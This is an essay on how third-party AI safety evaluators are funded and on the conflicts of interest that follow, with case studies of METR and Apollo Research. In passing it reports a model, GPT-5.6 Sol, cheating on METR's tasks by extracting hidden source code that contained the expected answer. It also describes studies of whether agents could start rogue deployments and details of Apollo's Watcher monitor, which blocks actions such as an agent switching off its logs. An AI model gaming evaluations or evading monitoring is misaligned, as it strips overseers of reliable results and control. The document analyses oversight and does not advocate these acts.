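# How third-party AI safety evaluators sell their findings, and the conflicts of interest that follow

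## What evaluators sell, who pays, and how payment can bend a finding

A third-party AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's AI models or inspects its safety practices. The companies evaluated are mostly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others that develop "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The evaluators are non-profit research groups, security firms, university teams, consultancies and government institutes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI.

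Typically, the developer gives the evaluator access to a model, often shortly before release. The evaluator sets the model tasks, such as planning laboratory work with a virus or breaking into a practice computer network, and records what it does. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluation has been done this way, by outsiders who test a model through an external interface and see little of the developer's internal systems. Newer, embedded evaluators work inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to staff, documents and internal systems.

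A finding is what the evaluator concludes, whether the public reads it or only the client does. Many findings reach the public through a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, its risks and the tests behind those descriptions. The developer writes the card and decides how much to say about outside work. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention third-party evaluators without naming them.

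### What is for sale

The simplest product is the test itself. The client pays for the evaluator's staff and expertise over a fixed period. Outsiders rarely see the prices, because developers and evaluators negotiate confidential contracts case by case. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000 when it lasts from some weeks to a few months and the evaluators accept most of the company's statements without checking them. Brundage and colleagues put the cost at $1m or more when the evaluators spend months gathering their own evidence.

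Evaluators usually provide a report with the test, and a report that the client can keep private is a rather different product from one that the evaluator will publish. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat the tester's work product as OpenAI's confidential information and require OpenAI's written approval before the tester publishes. A developer has sensible reasons to want these terms, since a detailed account of how to get round a safeguard would also show others how to do it. But the terms also cover findings that are merely embarrassing to the developer.

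Evaluators can also sell advice, such as which risks to test for or how to fix a weakness. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress and tests models, aims to charge its partners at least as much as industry consultants do. It puts any profit back into its mission and promises to disclose industry sponsorship. Large consultancies are entering the field too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has partnered with one of them, Accenture, to set up a full-service evaluation practice.

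Evaluators can also sell tools, such as a monitor or filter that the developer installs, which can keep earning money long after the test is over. They can license a bank of questions or tasks to developers, but this works only while the answers stay out of the models' training data. Another product is a certificate stating that a product or company meets some standard, which the client can show to its customers, insurers or regulators.

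An evaluator's incentives depend on which of these provides most of its income. A private report is worth money to a developer who thinks the work is good, even if nobody else has heard of the evaluator, whereas a certificate is worth almost nothing unless strangers trust it. An evaluator that sells certificates therefore has more to lose from a bad reputation, but also more to gain in the short run from issuing a large number of them.

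### Checking, attacking, helping out

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gave three purposes for outside assessment in its August 2025 report *Third-Party Assessments*.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. The evaluator may rerun important tests with the same prompts and scoring, especially when a result is just below a danger threshold. Or it may check whether a test measures the right thing, such as whether a hacking exercise requires real attack skill or only puzzle-solving, or review the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release.

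Robustness means testing the same safety claim by other methods. The evaluator runs its own tests or tries to break the safeguards as a criminal would (red-teaming). Supplementation means providing extra labor and rare expertise. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that the developer then uses internally.

OpenAI has bought all three. For its model GPT-5, outside groups ran their own tests of long autonomous work, deception and hacking. For gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, OpenAI itself trained deliberately dangerous versions to see how much harm a hostile user could do with it. It then asked outsiders to criticise the method, because few of them had the infrastructure to repeat the experiment. For biology, a panel of experts tried their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice.

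Supplementation differs somewhat from the other two purposes. The Forum describes it as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing tailored assessments or adding capacity, so the outsider works more or less as temporary staff. The Forum also says that developers may combine the three purposes, but a firm that designs a developer's biology test and later confirms that the developer's biology testing is sound is assessing its own work.

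Evaluators' work includes both producing facts and judging what they mean. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood, calls these fact generation and evidence analysis in a post on the forum LessWrong. The British government's AI Security Institute generates facts when it measures how well a model can carry out a cyberattack, while METR, a non-profit evaluator, analyses evidence when it reviews Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Buck thinks the skills are different enough that it is not obvious any organisation should do both, and sees no particular benefit in having the same organisation try to break into a company's systems and write the overall assessment.

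Payment can distort both factual results and judgements, though probably in different ways. A factual result, such as "the model completed 14 of 20 tasks", is risky to fake because anyone with the same access could rerun the test. But payment can still influence which tasks the evaluator chooses and how hard it works to get the model's best performance. Payment can influence a judgement, such as "the safeguards are adequate", at every step, especially when the conclusion rests on evidence that readers cannot see. Buck calls this practice "evidence-laundering" but insists that the term is not an accusation.

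### Who pays, and what they hope to hear

Under the client-pays model, the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues describe this as the usual arrangement when evaluators are paid; unpaid evaluations tend to happen because a developer has agreed to give an evaluator access. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either direct payment or free use of its models, and some decline it.

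A developer has a real interest in hearing privately about a dangerous flaw before the public does, because an incident costs more than a test. It also wants public support for its claims. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) rightly describes outside work as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add that a good audit can win government contracts and may serve as evidence in court, so public support also has financial value.

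Business customers want to know whether a model is fit for their intended use. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capabilities as a credence good, which in economics means something whose quality the buyer cannot properly judge even after buying it, such as a car repair. Before the purchase, the customer should want a strict evaluator. Afterwards, it has somewhat more reason to want a clean report, because an independent assessment also documents that it took reasonable care.

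Insurers need to judge how likely a loss is and how large it would be, because they lose money on claims if they underestimate the risk and lose business to rivals if they overestimate it. Brundage and colleagues therefore call insurers natural buyers of audits, but they also say there is little evidence on how alternative payment models perform, and they don't yet recommend any.

Donors mostly pay for knowledge that no company would buy. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' giving, describes a $200,000 grant to the research group Apart Research for six months of tests of whether models manipulate people. The tests were on behalf of the European Union's AI Office, which needed the results before its enforcement powers took effect, so a private donor was in effect paying for a regulator's research. An article in Tech Policy Press, *A plan to fund independent assessments of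 general purpose AI*, calls such money unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead. Donations can also create a conflict of interest, because a foundation that gives out of fear of AI catastrophe may find an alarming result more interesting than a dull one, and evaluators need their grants renewed.

Governments want to know how safe AI systems are. The British institute's mission, set out in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is to give them an empirical understanding of this. Governments also want their economies to use AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, wrote in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) that third-party evaluators are "crucial to supporting trusted adoption". These two aims can conflict when an evaluation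 finds safety problems.

The best count so far of outside evaluations and their funders is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The study traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisations that ran them, and then to those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves, which leaves roughly 165 for everyone else, or a little over two per card. The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' cards, and some of them take money from developers they help to evaluate.

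Outside evaluators get their funding from the same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Researchers compared this pattern with a random allocation of funders and found the actual funding significantly more concentrated. A system card that cites several outside evaluators may therefore offer less independent confirmation than it seems to, if the same donor funds them all.

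The map's main gap, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it shows only what evaluators and funders disclose. If a card doesn't name an evaluator, that evaluator can't be traced to a funder. Counting citations also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a two-month investigation. The 68% therefore reflects what developers report in their cards, and is only a rough guide to how the effort is divided.

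### Three ways for money to pull

The best-known conflict is dependence on repeat business. An evaluator that wants next year's contract has an incentive to be lenient this year, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that this incentive is stronger when developers can shop around for evaluators. The obvious safeguard is to ban contingent fees, which depend on what the evaluator concludes. OpenAI says it never makes payment contingent on results. Brundage and colleagues support such a ban but consider it insufficient, because an evaluator may still suspect that future work depends on a favorable finding.

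Refusing the money does not fully solve the problem either. An evaluator funded by donations still needs the developer's permission to test the next model, and the developer can withdraw access as easily as a fee. Having other work helps. A firm with three clients depends on keeping them, but Buck says that for Redwood, losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

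A second conflict of interest arises when an evaluator also sells remediation, the work or products that fix the problems its findings reveal. An evaluator that sells a filter against misuse, for example, has a motive to describe each hole in the client's present filter as large and urgent, because each one is a sales lead. This motive applies only to problems the evaluator can fix. Findings can be skewed even if nobody lies, because evaluators naturally look hardest where they have expertise, which tends to be where they have products.

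Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators from also selling repairs to the developers they test. They borrow the idea from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the American law that bars auditors from selling certain non-audit services, such as some kinds of consulting, to the companies they audit. A reasonable argument for allowing evaluators to do both is that whoever found a flaw often understands it best, and a developer in a hurry may not want to explain it to a second firm. Brundage and colleagues point to penetration testing, in which hired specialists break into a client's computer systems. Those testers repeatedly work with clients to fix problems while keeping an adversarial frame of mind. How far that carries over to AI depends a good deal on whether the tester only helps with the repair or depends on it for income.

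A self-review conflict arises when an evaluator judges work or products it supplied. Kalkar and colleagues want the evaluator to set out what evidence would show that a problem has been fixed, and then to test again after the company has acted. This procedure is sound when the company or another supplier made the fix. When the evaluator made it, a second unfavourable finding means admitting that its own product failed, so it is easier to declare success. Pride would create some of this pressure even if no money were involved.

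These conflicts can bias findings in different directions. The same firm could be lenient about weaknesses it cannot repair, severe about those it can, and lenient again about those it has already repaired. A harsh report therefore doesn't prove that the evaluator is independent. To guess which way a finding might lean, a reader has to know what else the evaluator sells and whether the client has already bought it.

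(There are other financial interests too, shares above all. Epoch AI holds some semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Brundage and colleagues recommend that nobody who leads an audit should own shares directly in the company under audit.)

### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how the incentives compare. The $1m fee, though also invented, is in line with the estimate by Brundage and colleagues for a fairly thorough engagement.

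Suppose that a developer pays an evaluator $1m a year. After a favourable report the chance of renewal is 0.9, and after an unfavourable one it is 0.6. Call the value of the relationship V, on the assumption that reports are normally favourable. It consists of this year's fee plus a 0.9 chance of being in the same position next year:

V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 1/(1 − 0.9) = $10m.

If this year's report is unfavourable, the evaluator still collects its $1m but has only a 0.6 chance of keeping the rest, for an expected total of 1 + 0.6 × 10 = $7m. The unfavourable report reduces its expected income by 0.3 × 10 = $3m, three times the annual fee. The contract doesn't make the fee contingent on anything, so the whole penalty comes from the lower chance of renewal.

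Suppose the evaluator also sells a fix. The developer will consider buying it only if the evaluator reports a problem, and in that case the chance of a sale is 50%.

| What the evaluator can sell | Loss from renewals | Expected profit on the fix | Net effect of an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | −$3m | 0 | −$3m |
| A fix with a $2m margin | −$3m | +$1m | −$2m |
| A fix with an $8m margin | −$3m | +$4m | +$1m |

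With the small product, the evaluator still has an incentive to be lenient, but a weaker one. With the large product, it does better by finding a problem. The two pressures cancel at a margin of $6m. Selling remediation would be an unreliable way to offset a client-pays evaluator's leniency, because the balance holds for only one product at one price, and the full $3m penalty still applies to any weakness the product doesn't address. When the evaluator tests its own fix a year later, an unfavourable report again costs it $3m in renewals, plus any refunds and lost sales from a failed product.

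The example ignores that money in ten years' time is worth less than money now; at a discount rate of 10% a year, the $3m shrinks to $1.5m. It also treats the whole fee as gain, although salaries and computing would use up most of it. If the evaluator keeps a fifth of its fee as profit, an unfavourable report costs it only $0.6m, and then even the small product, with its expected $1m, is enough to reverse the incentive. (A non-profit anxious to keep its staff employed might still care about the whole fee.) The renewal chances are also guesses. A developer that wants to hear about flaws might be keener to rehire an evaluator that found one, in which case the first conflict disappears. Nobody has published figures for AI, and the evidence that payment changes findings comes from older trades such as accounting, credit rating and pollution control.

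The largest omission is reputation. An evaluator could lose its other clients, its donors and its standing with governments if someone later exposes a lenient report. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors' reputations depend almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work. If so, the threat of exposure should be a strong deterrent. But because exposure is uncertain, the potential loss has to be much larger than the temptation. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the loss would have to reach $60m to offset a $3m temptation, and few evaluators have that much to lose.

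Some distortions are also less likely to be exposed than others. If an evaluator wrongly passes a dangerous model, the error may come to light when the model does harm. Exaggerating a problem, and so selling a fix, is much harder to catch, because if no harm follows, the fix appears to have worked. An evaluator risks its reputation only with people who can read its findings, so this risk deters distortion least in private reports, where the only reader is the client who decides whether to renew the contract.

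## METR: assessments paid for by donors

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that charges no fees for its evaluations, so it has no contract renewals to lose. It studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, and became a separate organisation at the end of 2023. METR tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic and reviews Anthropic's own risk reports, but it has taken no funding from either company. It also doesn't sell filters or monitors, so it has no product to promote when it finds a weakness.

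### Where the money comes from

Donors provide nearly all of METR's income. The first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR's share was about $17m of the $38m for joint work with the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's other named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A system card that cites both METR and the institute therefore cites a grantee and its funder. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

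The sums have grown quickly. METR estimated in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5m in 2026, or $15m in all. In an August 2026 entry in its *Updates*, METR reported around $71m in commitments over the previous six months. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so the $71m is not annual income.

METR turns away gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through a fund that makes the payment on their advice. METR was less strict in an earlier fundraising appeal, when it was open to gifts from employees other than senior decision-makers, provided that these gifts made up less than half of its funding. In its current wording of the rule for donors, METR does not mention former employees or people who own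 shares in an AI company but don't work there.

The companies do give METR "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. A token is a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and the companies bill their customers by the token. Free tokens for testing a company's own model are hardly a gift, just as an accountant's access to the ledgers isn't one. But when METR uses them for other research or to write its software, they are closer to a donation in kind, because it would otherwise have to buy them. METR's funding statement doesn't give their dollar value, so outsiders can't compare them with the $71m.

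### The "reasonable person" test

METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in the relevant assessment. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the policy's thought experiment for deciding which conflicts matter. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment, and what those people contributed. They then imagine publishing all of it and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

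This is a better standard than asking staff whether they feel biased, since most people don't. But METR's staff still have to guess what a reasonable outsider would think, and they may guess badly if most of the people they know work in the same field. The quoted wording also concerns individual staff members, so no particular person is responsible for listing a conflict that everyone at METR shares, such as the need to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

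Outsiders can apply the test only to what METR chooses to tell them. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information, including details of its funding and its relationships with AI companies, into six levels of confidentiality.

### Good relations in place of fees

METR has been unusually open about its dependence on the companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, gives the best account. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). METR examined whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but lacked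 the means to make them highly robust.

No company had the right to approve the report, which METR considers a real improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. The companies could also redact or anonymise that information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note.

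METR attributes these choices partly to its reliance on "strong working relationships with companies". That reliance influenced the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, and some smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

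Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, though I would like to know whether METR treated weak but flattering claims the same way. The missing comparisons seem to me a more serious loss to readers.

A regulator or business customer would want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents worst, which is also the result each company would most dislike. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that it changed any of them to please anyone, but its good relations with the companies affected what it left out.

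METR therefore still has a reason to keep companies willing to take part again, because it depends on them for access even though they don't pay it. If Google declined next time, METR could still pay its staff. But an industry-wide report without Google would be less valuable to readers, and presumably to the donors who support METR because it can see what other outsiders cannot.

### An evaluation that OpenAI had to approve

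In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

The results were hard to interpret because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

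METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. It was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected misbehaviour by the model and shared the incidents.

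So the public received a fairly favourable judgement, based partly on OpenAI's own data, in a text that OpenAI's communications staff had approved. In its defence, METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidential material and leave conclusions about risk alone. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It adds that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The understanding held when the conclusion suited OpenAI, which was an easier test than an alarming conclusion would have been.

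Anthropic has had similar powers. It could edit the summary of METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). It could also veto or redact the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions to that review, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

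### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for its assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment. METR took no payment but used free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

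METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

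The October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, was published without redactions, while redactions removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November team had seen much more commercially sensitive material, so the redactions don't show that Anthropic had become more hostile in the intervening fortnight. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence.

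Access gave METR information that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

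Two other disclosures concern pressures that a ban on fees cannot remove. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could report the cancellation but not finish the check.

METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Such a review can catch a skewed calculation or an oddly generous sentence, but it is less likely to catch an omission, such as an awkward question that the evaluator never asked in an interview. The problem is likely to recur because METR deliberately recruits people who might otherwise work at the companies. In its 2025 progress report, METR welcomed an economist whose previous job was at OpenAI.

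### Friends, tokens and shareholders

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator and compared the role to that of supervisors inside banks. The bluntest attack on METR's independence followed in September 2026, when Gyges (2026) answered "No" to the question in the title of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

Gyges's most serious objection concerns social ties. METR acknowledges, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Auditors of company accounts would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. That would partly address the main weakness of the "reasonable person"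 test, which is that METR's own staff apply it.

Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to check a company that employs thousands. The strength of this objection depends on what METR is expected to do. The November assessment took roughly 28 person-weeks, and METR lists 27 technical staff, so it could keep a team large enough for a similar assessment inside each of the four companies from the May report. It could not follow every important training run and decision at all four, which the comparison with bank supervision would suggest it needs to do. METR also lacks a bank supervisor's legal powers. Anthropic can end the access at any time, and Gyges expects METR's staff to be well aware of that.

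Gyges counts the free tokens as payment because tokens are the main thing AI companies sell. Gyges also links METR to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that used to be called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR emerged. Gyges describes Coefficient's main funders as investors in Anthropic, and points out that Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges also says that METR recently received $10m from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded, and suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

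METR's own statements confirm only part of this chain, namely its origin in the Alignment Research Center and its earlier joint project with RAND. Its public list of supporters includes neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, but the list ends with "many others", so it does not show whether the $10m grant exists or on what terms. The suspicion about the grant's purpose is a guess.

On 28 November, Bak-Coleman made a broader version of the argument about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The argument is that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman imagines the same arrangement with oil companies and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures", and asks whether METR's reasonable person would still trust the result.

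A map of connections can't prove that a donor changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman gives no example of this happening. It is also unclear which way such donors would push. Someone who owns part of Anthropic gains if METR is lenient, but the same person may give to METR out of fear of an AI catastrophe and be readier to believe bad news. Bak-Coleman replies that legitimacy also depends on appearances, whatever the donors intend. METR can't easily dismiss this, because its own test is about how much an outsider would trust the assessment.

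METR had conceded much of this before either critic wrote. It had already said that it did not intend to claim "to have audited anything", or to provide meaningful oversight. The May report included a similar warning that the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify.

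These disclaimers answer the charge that METR pretends to be a regulator, but they do less to stop other people from giving that impression. Amodei still made the comparison with bank supervisors, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described METR as "an independent monitoring group".

### What donations buy, and how far they stretch

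Donations paid for METR's experiment with experienced programmers, who consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. Companies that sell these tools have little reason to commission such a study.

Donations also make it easier for METR to criticise the companies it assesses. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Its objections included the small sample and the framing of a survey of model use. Three months later Anthropic gave METR access for the eleven-week assessment, and in October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting employee-like access. METR did not lose its access over this unfavourable report, but it still warned in November that it might if it criticised redactions in future.

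METR still has a self-review conflict even though it charges no fees. It helped develop the idea of frontier safety policies, in which companies commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, and it has advised companies on writing them. It now reviews risk reports from companies that adopted such policies, and it has some stake in the policies turning out to be useful.

Money does not currently look like the main limit on METR's growth. $71m could pay for up to seventy thorough engagements if METR did nothing else, at the $1m or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for each. Finding researchers is harder, because METR competes for them with the AI companies. It advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", so if the companies raise their pay, the same donations will buy fewer evaluators. METR would then have to go back to its donors, whereas a firm that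 charges fees could pass the cost on to its clients.

A commercial evaluator earns more when another developer wants an assessment, while METR only takes on more work. Anthropic is already paying for some evaluation. It will pay Accenture to embed evaluators, although Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. If METR needs much larger gifts, many of the people able to make them will have grown rich from AI. METR's rule excludes donors who still work at frontier companies, but accepting money from the rest would strengthen Bak-Coleman's case.

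## Apollo Research: paid evaluations and a monitoring product from one company

Apollo Research charges developers for evaluations and sells software, while METR does neither. Apollo tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. Its software, Watcher, monitors working AI agents for bad behaviour, including some that Apollo also tests for in its evaluations.

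### From sponsored project to company

Apollo started in London in May 2023 with eight researchers and engineers and a fiscal sponsor, the non-profit Rethink Priorities. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that takes in donations for a new project and handles its legal affairs. In its launch post, Apollo said it expected to leave the sponsor within 6 to 12 months but had not decided whether to become a non-profit or a company. The founders thought they might sell audits, red-teaming or tools for examining the inside of a model, but they were "wary of the potentially misaligned incentives of this path" and would have preferred to rely on donations and public money alone.

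Apollo's move away from non-profit status took more than two and a half years. Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Demand for its evaluations was growing quickly, and Apollo thought that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. Donors would still fund part of its policy work and some of its research.

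The investment firm 50Y led the new company's seed round, a start-up's first substantial fundraising. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Apollo did not announce how much they paid or what share of the company they received. None of them is a frontier developer. But Apollo raised the money specifically to build its product, so these investors presumably care a good deal about whether Watcher sells.

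Donations had paid for much of the know-how that the company now wanted to use commercially. If the non-profit had given away its intellectual property for free, the donors would in effect have made a gift to the shareholders. Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value the property, and the company paid the non-profit the assessed price. This is the proper way to do it, though outsiders can't judge the price because Apollo published neither the figure nor the valuer's name. Apollo had not decided the non-profit's future, but suggested that it might spend its remaining funds on evaluations, the science of scheming and policy on loss of control. The company works on all three, so the donors might reasonably ask whether it could receive any of that money.

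Apollo also reserved some board seats as "mission seats". Their holders must be independent of the company and its funders, and have a special mandate to put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts of AI progress. The board had three seats in January. Apollo reserved the third, and will reserve the sixth once the board grows to that size. Mission directors would hold a third of the votes on a board of three or six, but only a fifth on a board of five. Apollo did not mention a veto in its announcement, so the other directors could outvote them on ordinary matters.

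Kokotajlo's mandate is also to protect the mission, which isn't quite the same as protecting Apollo's neutrality. A director who believes that Watcher makes the world safer has a good reason to want more sales for the sake of the mission.

### A fee, and nothing else

Apollo published its payment rules eight weeks before the conversion, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, and it refuses contingent fees. Outside those contracts, it refuses "miscellaneous grants or investments" from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation may not take part in its evaluation, and Apollo turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

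Apollo charges for evaluations because it wants evaluation to grow into a proper industry, modelled on larger and older ones, and believes this requires paying evaluators fairly. It presents charging as its policy for now and allows that other mechanisms may be promising once the field has matured.

I find this argument more persuasive than it first sounds. If a donor funds an evaluation that is free to the developer, the donor is subsidising a wealthy company's safety testing. Charging only a normal fee also limits the developer's financial leverage over the evaluator, because a developer that gave grants as well could threaten to withdraw those too.

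But a fair market price is hard to know when the contracts are confidential. Brundage and colleagues' price estimates vary so widely with the depth of the work that a generous developer could overpay by several hundred thousand dollars without the fee looking odd. The excess would amount to the kind of grant that Apollo refuses. If Apollo published its fees, even as rough ranges, outsiders could check for overpayment.

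### Watcher

Apollo introduced Watcher and announced a partnership with the networking company Tailscale in February 2026 (*Apollo x Tailscale*, 2026). Watcher monitors coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, often with the same permissions as the engineer in charge. Watcher Analyze reviews past and current sessions, and Watcher Live checks each action before the agent carries it out.

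*Announcing Watcher Live* describes three stages for checking an AI agent's actions. Fixed rules first approve or reject obvious cases, such as reading a file, and settle 55% of actions in Apollo's own traffic. A cheap AI model then screens the rest and passes on suspicious ones, about 6% of all actions, to a stronger model for the final decision. The stronger model scores each action's severity from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic for the organisation), and by default Watcher stops actions that score 6 or more. Apollo's list of dangers includes leaking private data, deleting things the user wanted to keep, and "oversight subversion", such as an agent switching off the logs of its actions.

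Apollo reports that Watcher Live catches 93% of high-severity failures and blocks no harmless actions in the same test, while adding 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. The figures are useful to buyers, but Apollo produced them itself. It built the test set of 1,965 actions by inserting failures into real coding sessions, some of them its own, and then adjusted the product to do well on its evaluations. This is common practice among software companies, but it is still a small case of self-review, and an evaluator would probably treat a developer's figures with some suspicion if they were obtained this way.

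Apollo Research says in *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* that Watcher's users are engineering teams at multinationals and at fast-growing companies that build agents, and that together they run trillions of tokens a month through it. Some may pay nothing, because Apollo also offers a free version, which it promotes in *Watcher is now self-serve*. Larger organisations can arrange an enterprise version or run the software on their own machines. Apollo doesn't say how many customers pay, or whether any developer it evaluates is one of them.

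### Hobbhahn's argument for safety products

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's co-founder and chief executive, published *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) alongside the conversion, as a personal view. He uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that could automate AI safety research, for example by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months. An "AGI safety product" must make such systems meaningfully safer and make a profit.

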